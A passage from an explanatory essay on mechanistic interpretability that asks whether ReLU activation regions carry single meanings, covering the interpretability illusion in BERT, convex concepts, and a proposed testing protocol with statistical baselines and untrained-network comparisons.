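The remaining account considers what later layers do with the points in a region, and on this account one region can have two meanings. In the earlier example with first-layer neurons p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(y), the points (0.3, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.8) are in the same first-layer region, so the first layer applies the same map to both. The second-layer neuron r, with pre-activation p + q − 1, is off for the first point and on for the second. If r detects cats, the region contains both cats and other things.

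Adding r to the activation pattern splits the region in two, but the next layer may split the pieces again. Even when the pattern covers every hidden neuron, the output layer can assign several classes within one region, as Zhang and Wu found.

Later layers can also merge regions. Black and colleagues call it "representational convergence" when a network maps distant inputs with similar meanings, such as two very different pictures of cats, to nearby points in a later layer. The reverse, "representational divergence", is when inputs that start close together end up far apart. On this account, a region's meaning depends on which later layer one examines.

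The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recommends describing a network's parts by what activates them or what they affect, and preferably by both. For regions, this would mean combining the account based on inputs with the one based on later layers. The review also notes that researchers have no satisfying formal definition of a feature, so it is unclear how many features a description can contain and still count as one meaning.

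### How broad one meaning can be

Sharkey comments that a small region's "one thing" may be a combination of features, so whether the region has one meaning depends on the level of description. This is true even for single objects. When researchers train a sparse autoencoder with more features, one feature for cats may split into separate features for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats. One could conclude that the original feature had several meanings, or that it had one broad meaning. Sharkey and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether this splitting is a problem.

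They also point out that, with enough features, a sparse autoencoder could assign a separate one to every data point, which would make it less interpretable. ReLU regions are already close to this extreme, since He and colleagues found that nearly every occupied region held a single training example.

The number of units does not determine the level of description. Shafran and colleagues used the same number of Gaussian clouds for Llama and Gemma, but found mostly broad themes in Llama and mostly narrow ones in Gemma. For a fair test, researchers would have to choose the level of description before looking at the regions. Otherwise, they could always replace a failed description with a broader or narrower one.

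### Why "cat or car" is two meanings

A single description can fit any region if it is allowed to be a list. For example, "cat or car" is true of everything in a region that contains cats and cars. Every region is therefore monosemantic unless the definition excludes such lists.

Philosophers call a version of this the disjunction problem, which Jerry Fodor discussed in the 1980s. It arises for the theory that a mental symbol means whatever causes it. Horses cause the thought "horse", but a cow on a dark night sometimes does too. The theory then implies that the thought means "horse or cow on a dark night", so thinking "horse" on seeing such a cow would not be a mistake.

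Fodor's answer was that one cause depends on the other. Cows cause the thought only because horses do, but horses would cause it even if cows never did. To look for this dependence in a network, one could retrain it so that cats no longer fall in a region and check whether cars still do. If cars no longer fall there either, their presence depended on the cats and may have been a mistake. If they still do, both belong to the region's content. This test separates meanings from mistakes, but it doesn't settle whether two independent causes give the region two meanings or the single meaning "cat or car".

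Black and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if its features are *unrelated*. By this definition, "cat or car" is two meanings because cats and cars have too little in common. The classification can change if someone finds a connection. If the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts actually detects V shapes, as Cammarata argues, then cat faces and car fronts are instances of one feature.

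A less subjective standard is whether later layers treat the inputs in a region differently. InceptionV1 has separate classes for cats and cars, so some later part of the network has to distinguish them. A network that only had to separate "cats and cars" from everything else might never do so. In terms of that network's behaviour, a region containing both would have one meaning, though a person would still see two.

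### The interpretability illusion

Descriptions based on inputs also depend on which inputs a researcher uses. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using four collections of text and BERT, an early language model from Google. For each final-layer neuron they examined, they looked at the ten sentences that activated it most.

Neuron 221 had a clear but different meaning in each collection they describe. Among questions from Quora, it responded to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, its top examples were sentences that began with a date and described a historical event. In novels, they were sentences about people taking objects out of coats, pockets and briefcases.

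To find out how common this was, two people looked for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences. They did not know whether the sentences were top examples or a random sample. The results were:

| Sentences shown | Sets where both people found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% |
| Ten random sentences | 14% |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so finding a pattern is poor evidence that a network uses a direction as a unit. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

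This is partly because the collections occupy different parts of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different part of the space in each collection. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so each set of top examples has a theme, but that theme comes from where the sentences lie in the space rather than from the direction itself.

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish global concepts, which become more common as one moves in a given direction from any starting point, from local concepts, which form clusters but have no such direction. If mathematics were a local concept, sentences near "e = mc²" would contain numbers and symbols, but no direction would lead steadily towards more of them. Groups of regions could describe local concepts that feature directions could not, which favours the region view in this respect.

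Global concepts exist in BERT, but they are harder to find than they appear from a single collection of sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often particular words occurred in each group. The count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23–30% of neuron–word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four collections. Chance would produce about 1.7% in one collection and almost none in four.

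The illusion affects groups of regions too. Black and colleagues named their GPT2-small clusters based on text from a single collection, the Pile. A cluster that holds only decimal points in that sample may also hold version numbers or chess notation in another. This is less likely for a single region because it is so small, but a region that is empty in one collection may contain text from another.

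People, and language models used in their place, also tend to find a meaning in whatever they are shown. Shafran and colleagues included "no pattern" as an option when they asked for labels for their Gaussian clouds, but neither the human annotators nor the language model chose it often. The clouds may be that coherent, or the annotators may have been too ready to see a theme. Only a comparison with random groups of text would show which.

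### Class labels as a substitute for meaning

Class labels avoid this subjectivity because they are fixed in advance, which is why most of the numerical evidence concerns classes. But a network can assign the right class for a reason that has little to do with the label. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the people holding them. A region in such a network might contain only photos labelled as fish, which would give it a perfect purity score, even though "hand holding something" would describe it better.

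The labels fit early layers poorly for a different reason. These layers represent lines and curves, which do not have class labels, so a low purity score there may reflect only that mismatch.

Labels can also contain errors. Sharkey and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder feature that identified grammatical English sentences more accurately than a dataset's official labels. A test against those labels would count the feature as wrong wherever it corrected them. Using the network's own predictions instead of labels avoids this problem, but shows only what a region means for the final output.

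### A duck on a sunny day

A partition assigns each point to exactly one cell, but most inputs have several features. A commenter on the online version of the polytope paper gave the example of extracting what photos of sunny days have in common and combining it with a photo of a duck to get a duck on a sunny day. If features are directions, one can add the "sunny" vector to the duck's activations. This operation has no obvious equivalent for regions.

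If every combination of features needs its own cell, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. Twenty features that can each be present or absent require 20 directions, but 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cells. Knowing the cell for ducks on cloudy days would also not help anyone find the cell for ducks on sunny days.

Black and colleagues say that finding N clusters with their method is like finding N feature directions of which only one can be active at a time. They say this "clearly isn't optimal" for breaking a network into parts, and that a better method would allow several elements to be active at once.

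They also offer a partial defence. When feature directions overlap, each combination of features produces its own interference, which may push different neurons over their thresholds. If every combination has a different effect, each behaves like a separate feature, so it makes some sense to give each its own cell. They expect these interactions to have a learnable structure, so researchers wouldn't have to study a million combinations one at a time.

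The commenter suggested that photos of sunny days might share the on/off states of some neurons. If so, switching those neurons to match could make the duck photo sunnier. Suppose ducks turn on neurons 1 and 2, and sunny days turn on neurons 3 and 4. A duck on a cloudy day has the pattern [1, 1, 0, 0], and turning on the last two gives [1, 1, 1, 1].

This works only if the two subsets don't conflict. If sunny days turn neuron 2 off, no pattern can satisfy both. The new pattern may also be impossible. In the exclusive-or network, turning off the first neuron in the region [1, 1] would give [0, 1], which no input produces.

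Sharkey replied that this was one of the major questions to answer before polytopes could be really useful. The proposal to look for directions among activation patterns was Sharkey's attempt at an answer. A pattern that covers several layers records the path an input takes through the network, so a direction among such patterns would represent part of a path. One could understand the network by adding up the directions only if no neuron belonged to more than one of them, and Sharkey thought that condition was unlikely to hold.

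Partial patterns, which fix only some neurons, would let one input have several meanings. If neurons 1 and 2 are both on for ducks, and neurons 3 and 4 are both on for sunny days, then an image of a duck on a sunny day belongs to both sets of inputs. Because these sets overlap, they don't partition the input space. The unit of meaning would then be a group of thresholds, which is closer to a group of neurons than to a region.

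Shafran and colleagues' model instead combines regions with directions inside them, but each region, or cloud, has its own directions. If ducks and boats have separate clouds, "sunny" needs a direction in each, and nothing in the model identifies the two directions as the same feature.

Combining features is simplest if the network represents every concept as a direction, which is the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues cite Black and colleagues' paper among the works showing that this version is false for some models, but Black and colleagues themselves leave open whether networks rely mainly on linear representations.

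The review is less encouraging about regions as a tool for interpretability. It lists spline theory, the mathematics behind Black and colleagues' account, among several theories that either have not produced easily usable objects or have not been successfully connected to interpretability.

In the interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (Filan, 2025), Sharkey discusses his later work on a method that divides a network's weights, rather than its activation space, into simple parts that add up to the original. The method aims to use as few parts as possible for each input, but an input can use more than one, so the duck and the sunshine could have separate parts.

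The requirement for separate parts is practical. Anthropic's interpretability site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, argues that decomposing a model lets people reason about it "without fitting the whole thing in our heads". Black and colleagues concede that their regions describe a network more completely but do not yet provide features that people can understand independently.

### Convex concepts

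Research on human concepts gives a separate reason to think that regions could carry meaning. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that people represent things in spaces where distance reflects dissimilarity, and that natural concepts occupy convex regions of those spaces. Anything between two examples of a concept is therefore also an example of it. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024) mentions two of his reasons for proposing that the regions are convex, which are experiments on how people divide up colours and the ease of learning convex regions.

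Prototypes also produce convex regions if a person assigns each object to the concept whose typical example is closest. The points closer to one example than to another form a half-space, so each concept is the overlap of several half-spaces, which is always convex.

The proposal also rules out "cat or car" as a natural concept in some spaces but not in others. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch et al., 2023) points out that combining two convex concepts with "and" gives another convex concept, while combining them with "or" may not. If cats and cars lie far apart, the points between them are neither, so the combination isn't convex and doesn't count as a natural concept. But if cats occupy 0 to 1 on a line and cars occupy 1 to 2, the combination is convex.

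Every ReLU region is convex too, even in an untrained network, so convexity cannot distinguish meaningful regions from arbitrary ones.

A group of regions need not be convex. Take two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(y), and group the region [1, 1] with its two neighbours, [1, 0] and [0, 1]. The points (1, −3) and (−3, 1) are in the group, but their midpoint, (−1, −1), is in [0, 0], which is outside it. Grouping by Hamming distance, as Black and colleagues propose, can therefore violate Gärdenfors's condition even with only two neurons. If we instead fix the states of some of a layer's neurons and ignore the others, the resulting set is always convex in the space of that layer's inputs, because it is an intersection of half-spaces, one for each fixed neuron.

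Gärdenfors also has an answer to the composition problem. According to *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), a property such as "red" is a convex region in a single domain, here colour. A concept such as "apple" combines regions from several domains, such as red, round and sweet from colour, shape and taste, with weights for how much each domain matters. A duck on a sunny day could likewise have one region for the animal and another for the weather. A ReLU network's activation space isn't already divided into domains, so researchers would have to find them.

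Tětková and colleagues measured how convex classes are inside trained networks. They took pairs of inputs that the network assigned to the same class, placed ten evenly spaced points on the line between their activations, and ran these through the remaining layers. The score is the share of points that the network assigned to that class.

They also used a score that follows the data, because real activations may lie on a curved surface. They linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours, found the shortest path between two members of a class, and calculated the share of points along the path that belong to that class. With random labels, this score is about 1 divided by the number of classes, or 25% for four classes and 0.1% for a thousand.

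The tests covered images, text, speech, movement data and pictures of blood cells. All the scores were well above those for random labels, and training a network on the classes generally raised them. However, the straight-line score in the last layer is always 100% when the network's own predictions define the classes. Each class is then the set of points where its output is the highest, which is an intersection of half-spaces, so a straight line between two points in the class stays inside it.

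Classes that were more convex before this extra training tended to be easier to recognise after it. The correlations were 0.22 and 0.24, so convexity accounted for only about 5% of the variation, though Tětková and colleagues call the association strong. In *Peeking inside AI brains*, a summary from the Technical University of Denmark, Jensen (2025) writes more definitely that more convex regions make a model better at learning a specialist task. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, found that convexity in image transformers correlated with how well the models matched human behavioural data.

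These scores describe whole classes, each of which may span a huge number of ReLU regions, and they don't use activation patterns. They are compatible with groups of regions carrying meaning, but convex concepts are equally expected if features are directions. If "cat" is a direction and an input counts as a cat above some threshold along it, all the cats lie in one half-space, which is convex.

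## How to test whether regions are monosemantic

In a footnote, Black and colleagues say that any algorithm that groups nearby activations or activation patterns should find monosemantic clusters. If so, finding such clusters is not evidence for regions in particular. A useful test has to compare groups made from activation patterns with similarly sized groups made another way.

The protocol below has six steps and a set of comparison cases. Its parts come from published methods, but the combination is new and nobody has tried it yet.

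### Choose the layer and the neurons

If regions are defined by whether each neuron in the network is on or off, nearly all of them contain a single input from the dataset, so the test should define regions using fewer neurons. This may lose little information, since He and colleagues found that adding earlier layers to the last layer's activation pattern did not consistently improve the accuracy of simple classifiers.

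Some published methods use very few neurons. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that warns when an input's pattern is unlike those seen in training. The monitor recorded the 40 neurons of the last hidden layer for handwritten digits, and only the quarter of an 84-neuron layer that most affected the "stop sign" score for stop signs.

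*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) uses only eight neurons in one transformer layer to predict whether a token is among the quarter that the layer treats most nonlinearly. The neurons' on/off states gave 79.2% accuracy and their full activation values gave 78.8%, so discarding the values did not reduce accuracy. But if one token in four was positive, always answering "no" would score 75%, so these eight neurons carry little information about the answer in either form.

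Pure groups are easy to find in the last hidden layer of a classifier, so the test should include at least one middle layer. Researchers should name the layers in advance and report the results for all of them.

### Make units that hold many inputs

The unit can be a Hamming radius, meaning all patterns that differ from a central pattern in at most r neurons. With 40 neurons, a radius of 1 covers 41 conceivable patterns and a radius of 2 covers 1 + 40 + 780 = 821. For each class, Cheng and colleagues collected the patterns of all correctly classified training images and added every pattern within the radius. They then counted how many validation images fell outside:

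| Radius | Digits outside | Of these, misclassified | Stop signs outside | Of these, misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | – | – | 4.58% | 54.54% |

They widened the radius until falling outside it predicted errors well. That suits a warning system, but it uses the labels to set the size of the unit. A test of meaning should set the radius by occupancy alone, for example by using the smallest radius at which 90% of held-out inputs share a unit with at least 20 others.

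A partial pattern is the other option. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, made one for each digit from the neurons that behave consistently for that digit. With a threshold of 0.99, the pattern requires a neuron to be on if it is on for at least 99% of the digit's training images, and off if it is on for at most 1%. Adding up their counts for all ten digits in the 10,000 MNIST test images gives:

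| Threshold | Images that match their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold brings more neurons into the pattern, so fewer images match it, but a larger share of the matches belong to the same class. At 0.99, the pattern for the digit 1 matched 959 of the 1,135 test images of 1s and no images of other digits. Geng and colleagues also proved that the network classifies every possible input with this pattern as a 1, including inputs that look like noise.

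Unlike single regions, these units are both large and nearly pure. But Geng and colleagues used the labels to build them, so the result shows that pure units exist, but not that a typical group of neighbouring regions is pure. The test therefore needs separate data for building, tuning and scoring the units, and the same procedure for every comparison case.

### Fix the standard of meaning first

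*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) shows why the standard for monosemanticity has to be set first. It describes two small hand-built networks that sort points in a plane into four quadrants. In one, each first-layer neuron responds to a single condition, such as x > 0 or y < 0, so the paper calls that network monosemantic and the other polysemantic. Taking the two diagonals as the basic features, instead of x and y, swaps the labels.

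Researchers should label the held-out inputs at several levels of detail before looking at any groups. A photo might have the labels "animal", "dog" and "terrier", along with labels for pose and background that played no part in training. A group of terriers and beagles is then pure at the level of "dog" but mixed at the level of breed. A group of cats and cars fails the test unless one of the labels chosen in advance covers both.

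Scoring each group at several levels gives it more chances to look pure. To correct for this, the best level should also be chosen separately for each group in the shuffled data.

The first of the two quadrant networks is also useful for testing a protocol. Its first-layer borders are the two axes, so its four first-layer regions are exactly the four classes. A protocol that fails to find meaning in those regions would not be worth running on a real network.

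### Score the groups above chance

Mutual information measures how much knowing an input's group reveals about its label. If a group holds aᵢ inputs, a label covers bⱼ inputs, nᵢⱼ inputs have both, and there are N inputs in total, it is the sum over all groups and labels of

(nᵢⱼ/N) · log(N·nᵢⱼ / (aᵢ·bⱼ))

Like purity, it rises as groups get smaller, whatever the labels mean. Klede, Schwinn and colleagues (2023), in *FastAMI*, describe the standard correction, called adjusted mutual information:

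AMI = (I − E) / (H − E)

Here I is the measured mutual information, E is its average when the labels are shuffled, and H is the average entropy of the groups and the labels, which is an upper limit on I.

Giving each input its own region does not raise the AMI. If two cats and two cars are each alone in a region, I is log 2, the maximum for these labels. But every shuffle of the labels also gives log 2, so E is log 2 and the AMI is 0. If the cats share one region and the cars another, I is still log 2, but only two of the six ways to assign the labels give pure regions. The other four give mixed regions, for which I is 0, so E is one third of log 2 and the AMI is 1.

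In *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, Romano, Nguyen and colleagues (2015) recommend AMI when the reference groups, here the labels, are uneven in size and some are small. AMI would therefore suit most concepts in text. For large labels of equal size, such as the ten digits, they recommend the adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of inputs that the two groupings both put together or both separate.

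Even AMI can favour some groupings by chance when researchers try several and keep the best. The standardised version divides I − E by the standard deviation of I under shuffling. Klede and colleagues repeat the advice to use it when more than three groupings are being compared and N divided by (groups × labels) is below 5. With 10,000 images, 500 groups and ten labels, that ratio is 2. Researchers should also report the share of inputs each grouping covers, since a clustering method can score well by leaving out difficult inputs.

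### Have blind raters predict membership

Labels cover only the meanings that someone thought of beforehand. To find others, one rater can describe a group from half of its members, and a second rater can use the description to pick out the other half from a mixture. Tigges and colleagues tested neurons this way, and also had AI agents write new text to activate them. This text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. For regions, one could write a new input from the description and check whether it lands in the group.

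In a test of region groups, the wrong answers should come from the nearest other groups, because random text is usually easy to rule out. The 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues reported was against random text.

A good description can be hard to write even when the pattern is clear. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid descriptions by showing a rater five short texts, four of which activate the same sparse autoencoder feature, and asking which one doesn't. People averaged 65% accuracy across 56 features, compared with 20% for guessing. A language model's scores for the features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, so models could do most of the rating. The human raters were Paulo and Belrose themselves, so a test of regions would need independent raters.

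In another version of the test, all five texts activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength. With four strong examples and one weak one, a model found the odd one out 51% of the time. A similar test could check whether meaning changes within a region group, using four inputs from the group's centre and one from its edge. If the group has a single meaning, raters should pick out the edge input close to 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

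The raters should also see sham groups from the comparison cases below, without knowing which groups are real. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that people saw patterns along random directions in BERT as often as along its neurons, so a high score for real groups is weak evidence on its own.

### Move activations across borders

The last step tests whether the network itself treats the edge of a group as important. Let F be the part of the network after the chosen layer, x a real activation, Δ a step away from it and J the matrix of the affine map in x's region. If no border lay in the way, the output would change by JΔ. The effect of the borders is therefore

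‖F(x + Δ) − F(x) − JΔ‖

In the exclusive-or network, a step from x + y = −0.5 to x + y = 0.5 starts in the region where the output is 2x + 2y + 1. At the end of the step, that formula gives 2 but the network outputs 0.5, so the border at x + y = 0 accounts for a difference of 1.5.

Researchers can compare steps of equal length, some that stay inside a group and others that cross its edge. If groups have distinct meanings, the steps that cross should have larger effects and more often change the predicted class or word. Both ends of each step should be real activations, since language models have responded differently to artificial ones. For models without ReLUs, researchers can instead use the relative output distance of Janiak and colleagues, which needs no affine map.

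### Compare with cases where no alignment should appear

Each comparison case removes one explanation for a good score.

Shuffling the labels after training leaves the groups unchanged, so it shows how much of the score comes from their number and size. Training a second network on shuffled labels is a stronger test. This network also learns a decision boundary, and its biases also grow during training, but its labels carry no information about the real classes. If its polytope boundaries fit the real classes as well as the first network's do, the fit comes from training in general.

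**Random hyperplanes.** To separate the effect of the trained borders from that of the trained activations, researchers can keep the activations and replace a layer's M neurons with M random hyperplanes. Plan and Vershynin (2011), in *Dimension reduction by random hyperplane tessellations*, proved that, with enough random hyperplanes through the origin, the share that separates two points on a sphere is close to the angle between them divided by 180°, for all pairs at once. For two points 60° apart, the expected share is a third, so 3,072 random hyperplanes would produce a Hamming distance of about 1,024, with a standard deviation of 26.

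Random patterns therefore preserve distances well. If activations for similar inputs already lie close together, their random patterns will also cluster. So the pattern clusters that Black and colleagues found in GPT2-small might have appeared even with random boundaries.

The random hyperplanes also need offsets, because hyperplanes through the origin cannot separate a vector from a longer copy of itself, as *Non-Gaussian Hyperplane Tessellations and Robust One-Bit Compressed Sensing* (2018) points out. Researchers could choose each offset so that the share of inputs on the hyperplane's positive side matches the share that activates the neuron it replaces.

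Clustering the raw activations by distance, into the same number of groups with similar sizes, gives a baseline that ignores activation patterns. If these clusters score as well as the region-based groups, location in activation space explains the score and the region boundaries add nothing.

**Untrained networks** show how much structure comes from the inputs and the architecture. Comparing against them has become standard in some areas of interpretability, and a 2025 result shows what can go wrong without that comparison.

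### Random transformers with good scores

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies of them. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether highlighted words in a text activate the feature.

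At the largest model size, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models. The method can produce low scores, since they fell close to chance when Heap and colleagues replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise at each occurrence. A random network can still score well because it passes on information about which word it received, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe.

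Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect from more abstract features, but features in the random models mostly kept responding to one or a few tokens.

This result shows that a high average score must be compared with a random network's score before it counts as evidence of learning. Heap and colleagues note that it does not show that features from trained models are meaningless. Scores for regions need the same comparison. An untrained transformer might well have groups for the word "is" or for forward slashes, like those that Black and colleagues found in the first layer of GPT2-small. Labels that depend on context, such as the emotion in a passage, would be a harder test.

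The type of randomisation also matters. Heap and colleagues tested networks with their original starting weights and networks with weights redrawn to match the mean and variance of the trained ones. The redrawn networks resembled the trained ones more closely on several measures. Redrawing the biases in the same way would give a fairer comparison for regions in the scaling experiments on InceptionV1.

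Sparse autoencoders can also score well when parts of them are random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language models intact but fixed parts of the autoencoders at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. In artificial data with 3,200 known features of varying frequency, three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7–9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

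### Match pairs on distance

For border counts, researchers can compare only pairs at the same distance instead of dividing by distance. They should also match the lengths of the activation vectors. If two vectors have lengths a and b and are d apart, the midpoint between them lies

½·√(2a² + 2b² − d²)

from the origin. For two vectors of length 100 that are 120 apart, this is 80. Fixing a, b and d therefore fixes how closely the line passes by the origin, where borders may be denser.

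The following numbers are invented. Suppose researchers match pairs in this way and count every crossing on the line between them:

| Network | Borders, same class | Borders, different classes | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 200 | 212 | 6% |
| Untrained | 180 | 189 | 5% |

The untrained network in the second row already has an excess of 5%, so learning accounts for only one percentage point of the 6%. The untrained network might have this excess because images of different classes differ in their broad outlines, and random neurons also respond to those.

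Even that one-point difference may be noise. If repeating the experiment with new networks gives each excess a standard error of 0.5 points, the difference between them has a standard error of √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.7 points. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 2.4 points, which includes zero. With four times as many networks, the interval would shrink to about 0.3 to 1.7. The standard errors within each network should come from resampling images, not pairs.

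### What each outcome would mean

Researchers should decide in advance how large a difference counts. The test may also be unable to settle the claim about single regions, because it needs regions that contain at least two held-out inputs. In that case, researchers can still use the linear feasibility test to check the predicted classes.

| Claim | Would support it | Would weaken it | Would refute it |
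|---|---|---|---|
| Single regions are monosemantic | Inputs in the same region share a label more often than equally close inputs on opposite sides of a border, and more so than in an untrained network | Equally close inputs share labels just as often across a border | Regions with many realistic inputs are usually mixed at every level of label fixed in advance |
| Region groups are monosemantic | Groups beat all the comparison cases, blind raters can predict their members, and crossing their edges changes the output more than equal steps inside them | Groups beat shuffled labels but only tie with random hyperplanes or plain-distance groups | Well-filled groups score no better than shuffled labels, and raters do no better than guessing |
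| Borders follow meaning better than distance does | At matched distance, the excess of borders between different meanings is clearly larger in trained networks than in untrained ones or those trained on shuffled labels, including for meanings that were not training labels | The excess is no larger than in an untrained network, or appears only for the training labels | At matched distance, precise measurements find no excess in the trained network |
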